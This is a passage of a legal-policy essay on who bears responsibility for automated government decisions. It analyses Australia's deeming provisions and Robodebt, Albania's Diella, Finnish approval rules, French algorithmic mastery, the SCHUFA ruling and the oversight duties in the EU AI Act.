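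A clause making the decision the Minister's also does not give a court more evidence about the automated system. Courts usually review a decision on the material that was before the decision-maker, and Daly points out that this material will not include much of the relevant information about the system. Canada, for example, automatically approves the eligibility of simple applications for temporary residence and sends more complex ones to officers. Officers who see only the difficult files may gradually become more suspicious of all of them, and nothing in one applicant's file would reveal this.

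### Six cases under one clause

Suppose that the payslip system runs under a clause worded like section 6A, and that the Secretary has made an arrangement for its use.

| Case | Does attribution name an author? | Is the result lawful? | Who held real control? | What is settled, and what is argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code applies the Act correctly | Yes, the Secretary | Yes, if the facts are right and the process was fair | The staff who set and approved the rules | The clause settles who decided, and the Act settles the rate |
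| A coding error treats a 28-day payslip as covering 14 days | Yes, the Secretary | No, because the rate is wrong | The programmer, perhaps without knowing it | Settled that the Act overrides the code |
| The system has no step for a discretion the Act requires | Probably the Secretary | No | Whoever designed the process | The Commonwealth Ombudsman found such cancellations unlawful; no court has ruled on them |
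| A contractor changes a rule without approval | Disputed | No, if the new rule departs from the Act; arguable if it does not | The contractor | Argued; it depends on what "under the Secretary's control" means |
| Someone without authority starts a run under approved rules | Perhaps the Secretary, since the arrangement covers the program | Arguable, and only if the Act allowed a decision at that point | The person who started the run | Argued |
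| A supplier updates a model without telling the department | Disputed, since the arrangement may not cover the new version | No, if the new version departs from the Act; hard to tell until someone tests it | The supplier | Argued |

The clause's effect is clearest when the department's own process produced the result and least certain in the last three cases, where someone outside that process took control.

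Suppose the contractor's change lowers 400 people's payments by $12. If the law attributes the new rates to the Secretary, those people have a decision to appeal, and they win if the Act entitles them to more. Without attribution, their payments have dropped although nobody has legally decided anything, and they may have to work out which court or office can restore the money. Attribution will therefore often help the people affected, even when the Secretary didn't know about the change. But it also lets the department correct the 400 rates as ordinary errors and never explain how a contractor was able to set them.

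The problem with the unauthorised run is timing. The approved rules may have been due to run on Friday, after the deadline for sending in payslips, but a technician started them on Monday. Every calculation follows the rules, but people who still had four days to send their payslips get a rate based on incomplete information. If the Act gave them those days, the decisions came too early to be lawful, whoever made them.

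A supplier's update may also fall outside the clause if the model only scores claims for fraud risk, because a score is probably not a "decision" that section 6A can attribute to the Secretary. The Secretary would be the legal author of a later decision to withhold payment, but the score that led to it would have no legal author.

### The case for deeming provisions

Deeming provisions are less strange than they can sound. Ministers and secretaries personally make only a small fraction of the decisions issued in their names, and under Carltona the law already treats an unknown official's judgement as the minister's. It can treat the output of a program that the minister's department chose, tested and runs the same way.

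Treating a named official as the author of the decision also protects citizens, which critics of the fiction tend to undervalue. If the woman with the payslip had to prove who was really in control before she could challenge her rate, the department could always point to someone else. Several people may also have shared control without realising it. Section 6A applies regardless of who did what, so she can simply challenge the decision as the Secretary's.

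Deeming provisions also leave the usual remedies in place. A person can still seek internal review, go to a tribunal or a court, or complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, and some clauses also let an official substitute a new decision. Repealing the clauses would put millions of correct, routine payments in doubt only because nobody had considered each one.

The argument about protecting citizens is the strongest part of this defence, because a claimant is much better off with a defendant and a decision to challenge than with neither. It makes Daly's description, "somewhat questionable", seem a little harsh.

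The comparison with Carltona is weaker because a wartime official could stop and ask a superior about an odd case, whereas a program with no rule for it will usually process it anyway. The minister could also ask the official afterwards what had happened. The remedies are limited too. Section 6A gives no power to substitute another decision, and section 495B of the Migration Act gives only a narrow one. Review normally starts only when someone complains, so wrong decisions can go unreviewed when the people affected assume that the computer must be right.

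The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The best arguments for deeming provisions concern who legally made an automated decision, and few critics want to leave that unsettled. The best arguments against the provisions concern other matters, such as whether a rate is correct, and defenders do not have to claim that naming the Secretary fixes a wrong one.

### Robodebt and the officials who chose averaging

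Senior officials and ministers had the real control in Robodebt. The case counts against the view that unlawful automation is mainly a problem of programmers taking power from their superiors.

The scheme compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income people had declared while on benefits. When the figures differed, the Department of Human Services (DHS) told the person to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or could not explain it, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which could be a whole year. It then recalculated each fortnight's benefit and demanded repayment of any excess.

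Under the invented rule used earlier, a payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $300 a fortnight. A man earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and receives benefits for the next 13, truthfully declaring no income. His employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

supposed debt = 13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $300) = $4,550

He actually owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to $5,005.

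The Social Security Act based entitlement on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so that someone with no income would get help when they needed it. The government also had to prove that a debt existed, as Huggins explains. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Federal Court made orders with the government's consent, recording that her averaged debt did not rest on "probative material". The government later settled a class action that involved repaying more than $720 million on about 430,000 debts, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

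Scholars disagree about whether section 6A applied to the scheme. Huggins cites it as the express authority for the automation, while Jobberns and Guihot say that Robodebt did not involve a deeming provision. Averaging was unlawful either way. If section 6A applied, the debts were legally the Secretary's decisions, but the Act still did not support them, because a clause that lets a computer make the Secretary's decisions does not change the income test the Secretary must apply. DHS had already raised debts by averaging in 2015, in a manual version of the scheme that preceded the online system.

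Officials had identified the legal problem with Robodebt well before the online system was built, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Huggins's 2021 description of Robodebt as an example of law wrongly translated into code now seems too kind.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS) warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, DHS acknowledged in a briefing to ministers that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the briefing on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the idea and work on the necessary legislation. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It left out averaging and falsely claimed that the way the government assessed income would not change. The Royal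 Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had changed, since it still involved 866,857 reviews and promised $1.1 billion in gross savings.

Changing the law would have retrospectively altered the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. The Royal Commission thought Parliament and the public would certainly have resisted this.

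Senior staff made other choices that had little to do with code. In the pilots, only about 40% of people got in touch, so DHS could expect to use averaging against most of those it wrote to. Staff left the compliance section's phone number off the letters to push people online. DHS asked for earnings records going back up to five years, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

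The software also had serious faults. It sometimes deleted declared income, and counted some earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names. Nobody had tested the screens on the people who would use them. A Deloitte expert told the Royal Commission that the data-matching lacked proper governance and controls, as IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes. Better programmers could have fixed the deleted income and the double counting, but the man in the example would still have received a demand for $4,550, because the system was designed to average his income.

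In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* records findings of serious corrupt conduct against two of them. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior DHS official, intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017 during an investigation of the scheme. The NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

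The NACC found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says the report clears him of the Royal Commission's allegation that he misled Cabinet.

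The findings about Morrison make it harder to say that someone at the top was simply in control. He could approve the proposal or stop it, and he had signed a document saying that the law needed to change. But if the later advice misled him, the officials who wrote it had a great deal of control over what he approved. A minister can lose control of a program because of a misleading briefing, even without ever seeing the code.

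Robodebt also weakens the argument that existing remedies are enough. People could ask for a review, yet the scheme ran in various forms for about four years. According to Huggins, the automated system sent 20,000 notices a week, whereas staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand. The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and two other oversight bodies had been ineffective in presenting "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance". Naming the Secretary as the author of each debt could not have helped the Ombudsman's investigators much when an official was misleading them.

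Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address the points at which information failed to reach people who could have stopped the scheme. The Royal Commission recommended that every new policy proposal state whether the law must change, and that any legal advice on the question go to Cabinet with the proposal. It also recommended that Services Australia bring tribunal decisions that raise important legal issues to senior officials' attention. For automated decisions generally, it wanted a clear path to review and business rules open to independent experts. An expert who read Robodebt's business rules would have found the averaging at once, while Cabinet could not have found it from the proposal it received. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

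### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. He said it would take over decisions on public tenders and keep them free of corruption. Diella had previously helped people use the government's online services.

The president's decree made the prime minister responsible for setting up the virtual minister, Diella, and for its functioning. A human being therefore answered for Diella, even though Rama seemed to be doing the reverse of what a deeming provision does, by giving the computer the title and leaving the humans out.

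But an official can be responsible for how a system functions without being the author of each result. Section 6A would make a benefit rate the Secretary's own decision, but if Diella ranked a company's bid last, the decree would not clearly make that ranking Rama's. The company would have to look to procurement law to find out which public body had decided against it.

Albania's National Agency for Information Society developed Diella with Microsoft and runs it. In December 2025 the agency's director and her deputy were placed under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated them on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations concerned the agency's own contracts, not anything Diella had decided, and an arrest does not prove them. They still raise a problem for Diella's main selling point, which was that nobody could bribe it. A dishonest bidder would not need to bribe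 Diella if someone at the agency could change the criteria it applied, and the decree did not specify who could do that.

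## Which other rules tie legal responsibility to actual control?

In Finland, an agency that automates decisions must record who approved the system's rules and who deals with its errors. Albania's decree on Diella did not require this. A French agency must understand its algorithm well enough to explain it. Under European data protection law, a company that only calculates a score can count as having made the decision. The EU's AI Act places duties on both a system's maker and the organisation that uses it.

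### Finland: an official approves the rules

In November 2019 Finland's Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, found that the tax administration was making automated decisions unlawfully. No statute provided for them precisely enough, and the agency had adopted them widely without a proper legal study. In one case, automatic requests for information did not resolve a contradiction in a taxpayer's records. The system then charged the taxpayer for tax already paid, plus a 20% increase, and the charge stood until the taxpayer asked for a correction.

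The ruling also concerned liability. Finnish officials are personally liable for what they do in office, both under criminal law and for damages. TemaNord (2024), a Nordic report on digital public administration, explains that a criminal case requires a high degree of certainty about who was responsible. That is hard to establish when no official handled the file.

In her response to Finland's draft law on automated decisions, *Lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, 2022), Sakslin opposed "artificial arrangements" in which officials sign a machine's decisions so that somebody is formally liable. She thought it more important to define who was responsible for how the system was built and how it worked, since an official's fault might lie in the design.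 Recent prosecutions had shown that it may be impossible to hold anyone liable if an agency has not assigned duties clearly. She also disliked fashionable titles such as "process owner" because they tend to obscure who is liable.

Parliament largely took this approach in amendments that came into force on 1 May 2023. The Administrative Procedure Act now limits what an agency may automate. A person must write the rules in advance, which excludes machine learning. An official must handle anything that needs case-by-case consideration, although the computer may finish the case afterwards. The agency must tell people that a computer decided their case. Anyone who did not get what they asked for must also be able to seek a correction free of charge, and an official normally handles that request.

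A second set of amendments, published in Swedish as *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (Finlands författningssamling, 2023), covers how the agency runs the system:

1. The agency writes down its rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful, and records who has which duty.
2. Someone whose job is to check that the documented rules are lawful approves them, and the agency records the name and date.
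3. Before launch, and whenever the system changes, the agency checks that the system does what the documents describe.
4. The agency makes a "deployment decision", which gives the legal reasons for using the system and identifies who made the decision, and publishes it online.
5. After launch, a designated person is responsible for monitoring quality. The agency must correct errors without delay and record their consequences.

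If a later change reopens the question whether the agency may use the system at all, the agency needs a new deployment decision. For at least five years after each case, the agency must be able to show which rules the computer applied and where a person took part. Public employees who carry out these duties can be criminally liable for official misconduct, even if they are not civil servants.

The KEHA Centre, which serves Finland's employment authorities, followed this procedure for the statements that benefit payers rely on to decide unemployment claims. Its deployment decision of 14 October 2024 names the head of unit who presented the proposal and the director who approved it, Jaakko Westerlund. If a jobseeker adds their own statement when invited to comment, an official must deal with it. This is a sensible way to handle facts that the program has no field for, such as an illness. But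 nobody can appeal against the deployment decision, so a jobseeker can challenge only what happened in their own case.

The main weakness is that an agency can stay outside these rules by having an official approve each decision. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office, PRH, explains that the law does not treat it as automated decision-making when its system drafts a decision for an officer. That is reasonable if the officer reads the draft carefully. But when the officer approves whatever appears, the agency avoids the duty to name the people responsible for the system's rules, even though those people still determine the result.

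Agencies themselves also decide which matters need case-by-case consideration. According to the KEHA Centre, the government's explanation of the law allows automation even where a statute leaves much room for interpretation, if the agency has a settled practice for deciding such cases. An agency could therefore automate a mistaken practice without anyone reconsidering it.

Since January 2024, an exception has also let the tax administration, whose system prompted the reform, automate some requests for correction. The requests must need no case-by-case consideration, or an official must have already handled the part that does. TemaNord reports that Parliament heard 27 expert opinions on the tax and customs law, compared with more than 60 on the general law, although the tax law allows more automation.

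### France: the agency must master its algorithm

French law banned fully automated administrative decisions from 1978 until 2018, when Parliament allowed them under certain conditions. A group of senators challenged the new law, arguing that officials would be giving up their power to assess individual cases and that an agency using self-learning algorithms would not know which rules it had applied.

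France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) but interpreted it strictly. The algorithm may assess a person only by rules and criteria that the "controller", the organisation responsible for processing the data, has set in advance. Those rules must follow existing law. The agency must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain its main features. A person can ask the agency to reconsider, and the agency may not then rely on the algorithm alone. It also may not base a fully automated decision on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

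The most important condition is *maîtrise*, or mastery. The controller must have enough command of the algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain to the person in detail and in intelligible form how it handled their case. The Conseil constitutionnel therefore concluded that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's "control and validation".

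Under this limit, an agency could still use machine learning by training and testing a model, then freezing it and approving that version, though it might struggle to explain an individual result. The limit would clearly rule out a model that keeps retraining itself on new claims and decides them on its own. It would also apply to a supplier that set up such a model and left the agency to find out what had changed.

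Under the ruling, an agency also may not let an algorithm decide alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. In Loomis, the Wisconsin court allowed a judge to consider a secret score so long as it did not determine the sentence. A French agency could likewise use a secret score if an official made the final decision.

Parcoursup, France's national platform for university admissions, shows what mastery involves in practice. Students register their choices, universities rank the applicants, often with a local algorithm, and the platform matches students with universities. Sciences Po Bordeaux designed its own ranking algorithm, according to *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by the Defender of Rights, the French institution that protects users of public services. The algorithm compares a student's grades with the class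 average, whereas the ministry's standard tool uses only the grades. It also favours students with grants and those from schools in a scheme to widen access.

| Share of applicants considered eligible in 2023 | Sciences Po Bordeaux's algorithm | Ministry's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the access scheme | 19% | 3% |
| Students with grants | 12% | 5% |
| Students from overseas France | 8.5% | 3.5% |

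The designer, Vincent Tiberj, calls this "a sociological choice", and the school made it knowingly. The Defender of Rights says that most institutions lack the technical skills and time to build their own tool and are happy to use the ministry's. They still have the power to rank applicants, but the ministry's settings probably account for much of the result.

Students have struggled to find out about these choices. The national students' union challenged a 2018 law that restricted access to universities' ranking algorithms, as the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) records. The court upheld the law but required each institution to publish its criteria after the admissions round and say how far it had used an algorithm.

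The duty of mastery falls on the organisation, so a French agency need not name the official who approved the rules. The 2018 ruling leaves a larger gap because it covers only decisions based solely on an algorithm. France's family allowance funds, for example, assign risk scores to claimants, and these influence whom the funds inspect. A person carries out the inspection, but the score may be the reason it happens. The Defender of Rights asks how the law should treat a process in which one fully automated stage plays a decisive role.

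### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The EU's highest court answered much of that question in December 2023. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain suitable safeguards.

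SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and the general method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

In case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, because it had not refused the loan, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

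The SCHUFA ruling takes nearly the opposite approach to a deeming provision. Section 6A of Australia's social security law attributes a program's decision to the Secretary, whoever determined it, and may not cover a fraud score. Under SCHUFA, the score counts as the decision if it settles the outcome in practice. The company SCHUFA was responsible for its own data processing, but a software company that scores claims on an agency's instructions usually processes data on the agency's behalf. In that case, the agency would be responsible for both the score and what its staff did with it.

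In 2019 Austria's national employment agency, AMS, developed an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups by their chances of finding work. People in the lowest group would get less help. According to the Defender of Rights, the algorithm marked down women, people with disabilities and people over 30, and it marked down mothers but not fathers. The data protection authority declared it illegal but lost the first appeal, and AMS eventually stopped using it. If staff had nearly always accepted the computed group, an affected woman would have a good argument under SCHUFA that the algorithm had decided how much help she got.

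She would have to show how much staff relied on the score, though, and the court set no threshold. An agency whose staff follow the score in 98 of 100 cases is plainly drawing strongly on it. At 70 of 100 this is less clear, since the staff may have agreed with the score for good reasons of their own. A person who sees only her own file cannot work out how often staff follow the score. Article 22 also works mainly through individual complaints, so one person may get a fresh decision while the faulty rule stays in use.

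The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with provisions that came into force in February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act relaxed the general restriction, so an agency may now automate most significant decisions that do not use sensitive data. The agency must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

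The word "meaningful" should stop an agency from avoiding these safeguards by just having an official sign off. A British court would probably find no meaningful involvement by the Revenue NSW officer who approved bank-account orders against 7,386 people from a page of green lights. Even a full eight-hour day would have allowed less than four seconds per person, and the officer was not looking at individual cases.

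Research on human overrides suggests that people who see only a computer's result are poor at noticing its errors, so what the officer can see should matter as much as how long they spend. The Act does little to address this. It requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, but it does not fully define "meaningful". Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, and a government that wanted to automate more could use that power to accept fairly limited review.

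### The EU AI Act: oversight by people with authority

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility between the "provider" that develops a system and the "deployer" that uses it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system.

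Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A public body that deploys a system must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the body has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the provider and suspend use.

The most useful requirement in Article 26 is that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system have the authority to do so. If Australia's aged-care tool were such a system in Europe, an agency could not satisfy Article 26 by appointing assessors and forbidding them to change the result. Article 14 requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it. That would also have been relevant to DEWR, whose system cancelled 45 people's payments after an official had ordered a pause.

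There is no case under either article yet. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits. For systems that public authorities already have in service by then, the deadline is generally 2 August 2030.

The bigger limitation is the Act's definition of AI. It covers a system that "infers" from its input how to produce an output, and generally excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. It would therefore probably exclude DEWR's cancellation system, the invented payslip calculator and Robodebt's averaging, along with most Australian government systems in 2024. Finland's law has roughly the opposite coverage, since it allows only fixed-rule systems to decide cases. A Finnish agency could still use a machine-learned system to advise its officials, and the AI Act would then apply if the use was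 high-risk.

### Which failures would these rules catch?

| Failure | Finland | France | Article 22 and the UK Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoding: the program treats a 28-day payslip as covering 14 days | Probably, because the agency must compare the system with its approved rules | Only if someone asks for an explanation and spots the error | Only if the person contests the result | No, if the system follows fixed rules |
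| Lost discretion: a payment stops without the choice the Act requires | Yes in principle, because an official must consider that choice | On review, when the agency must look beyond the algorithm | Perhaps, if the person asks for human intervention | No, if the system follows fixed rules |
| Unauthorised access: someone runs an unapproved rule or edits a claimant's record | The unapproved rule, probably; the edited record, probably not | Unlikely | Unlikely, though separate data security duties apply | Perhaps, through the logs of a high-risk system |
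| Supplier changes: an update alters who gets flagged | Yes for a system that decides cases, if the agency knows about the update | Yes, if the model revises its own rules and decides alone | Not the update itself, but the new scores may count as decisions | Probably, through monitoring and the provider's own duties |

Finland's approach catches the most errors, mainly because the agency has to check for them before anyone complains. Its two checks also cover the two ways a rule can go wrong. The person who approves the documents might notice that a rule misstates the Act, and someone comparing the documents with the system might find that the code doesn't match the rule. In Arkansas, a proper comparison could have found the diabetes error before it reduced anyone's hours of care.

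Section 42AF(2) is a harder test for Finnish law. DEWR would have needed an approved document stating that a recorded failure led to cancellation and explaining why the law allowed this. That explanation would have been wrong once Parliament changed "must" to "may", but somebody would still have had to notice, and DEWR's policy staff and lawyers could have misunderstood each other just as easily. However, one identifiable person would have been responsible for the system's quality and could have been prosecuted for neglecting that duty. That person would have had a stronger reason to read the amendment than a deeming provision gives a Secretary.

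An approval requirement is less reliable when senior officials want an unlawful system. Officials planning Robodebt had advice that averaging might be unlawful, and some of them might have approved the rules anyway. But they would at least have had to record their approval in a document that outsiders could request.

None of the four approaches deals well with someone who changes a claimant's payslip dates. The system would apply the rules correctly to the altered dates, and the record would look normal. Agencies would still need ordinary access controls that limit and log what each account can do.

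### Australia's planned framework

Australia has been working on common rules for automated decisions since the Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended them in July 2023. The Attorney-General's Department ran a public consultation, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025 and heard from welfare and disability advocates, migration representatives, lawyers, unions, businesses and academics.

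The Attorney-General's Department's consultation summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), reports 41 submissions and 20 survey responses. Participants wanted agencies to assess risks before launch, monitor systems afterwards, and give people clear explanations and ways to seek review. They also wanted points at which a person could step in, including to replace a wrong decision. No survey respondent thought the rules should be looser for computers than for officials, though 20 volunteers are not a representative sample.

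In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The framework was one of five AI safety priorities, and the Attorney-General's Department had begun consulting on much the same task 20 months earlier. By early December 2026, no bill to create the framework appeared to have followed.

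The Royal Commission also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body power to monitor and audit automated decision-making, including its technical aspects. The five priorities iTnews lists do not include such a body. The European rules mostly lack this kind of check and rely heavily on agencies to check themselves or on individuals to complain. An auditor could rerun old claims through a new version of a program, or compare business rules with an amended Act, without waiting for a claimant to suspect an error. The Commonwealth Ombudsman already does some of this when it investigates, but in the cancellation cases it reported after the harm had occurred.

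It is hard even to find out which agencies automate decisions. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to do so under a total of 64 Acts, using the kind of simple searches a member of the public might try.

| What the agency's required public information said | Agencies |
|---|---|
| It uses automated decision-making | 4 |
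| It mentions automated decision-making without confirming use | 9 |
| Nothing | 10 |

The four agencies that disclosed using automated decision-making did not clearly explain how they used it, and the OAIC found no agency with a published policy on it. Some of the other 19 may have had nothing to disclose, since an agency with the authority to automate decisions may not use it. Outside sources suggested that two of the 19 were probably automating decisions without disclosing it. For most of the rest, neither their websites nor outside sources showed whether they automated decisions.

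The OAIC thinks the Freedom of Information Act 1982 already requires agencies to publish information about their use of automation, because they must publish the information they use to make decisions that affect the public. It recommended that each agency publish the statute that authorises automation, the kind of system it uses, the decisions the system makes and any policy that governs it.

Section 10 of that Act may give claimants some help, because a person must not suffer from an unpublished rule if they could lawfully have avoided the harm had they known about it. Suppose the woman with the three-week payslip could have asked her employer for a fortnightly breakdown, had she known that the program would otherwise spread her pay evenly. She could argue that the department should not reduce her payment by applying a rule it had not published, but she would first have to discover the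 rule.

DEWR's Digital Protections Framework shows that a promised safeguard can go unfinished when nothing depends on it. The law gives a named official, the Secretary, a clear duty to make the framework, but the automated services kept running without it. Finland gave agencies 18 months to make deployment decisions for their existing systems, and an agency that missed the deadline could not lawfully keep using the system. An Australian framework would be much more likely to work with a similar condition.

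Parliament has been considering separate rules for particular programmes while the common framework remains unwritten. Aged-care assessors have had to use an automated classification tool since November 2025, and a Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate then passed a private member's bill that would require the tool to "support, not replace" an assessor's professional judgement. The bill had not passed the lower house when iTnews reported on it in July 2026.

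By contrast, a government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including exercising a discretion, making a judgement or forming a state of mind. Finland reserves such decisions for officials. The bill's wording would remove much of the doubt about whether a deeming provision can supply the mental process that the Pintarich majority required. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objects that the bill lacks adequate safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review. His concern seems justified, because if a program can legally form a state of mind, a claimant has even less to question unless someone must also publish the program's rules and answer for them.
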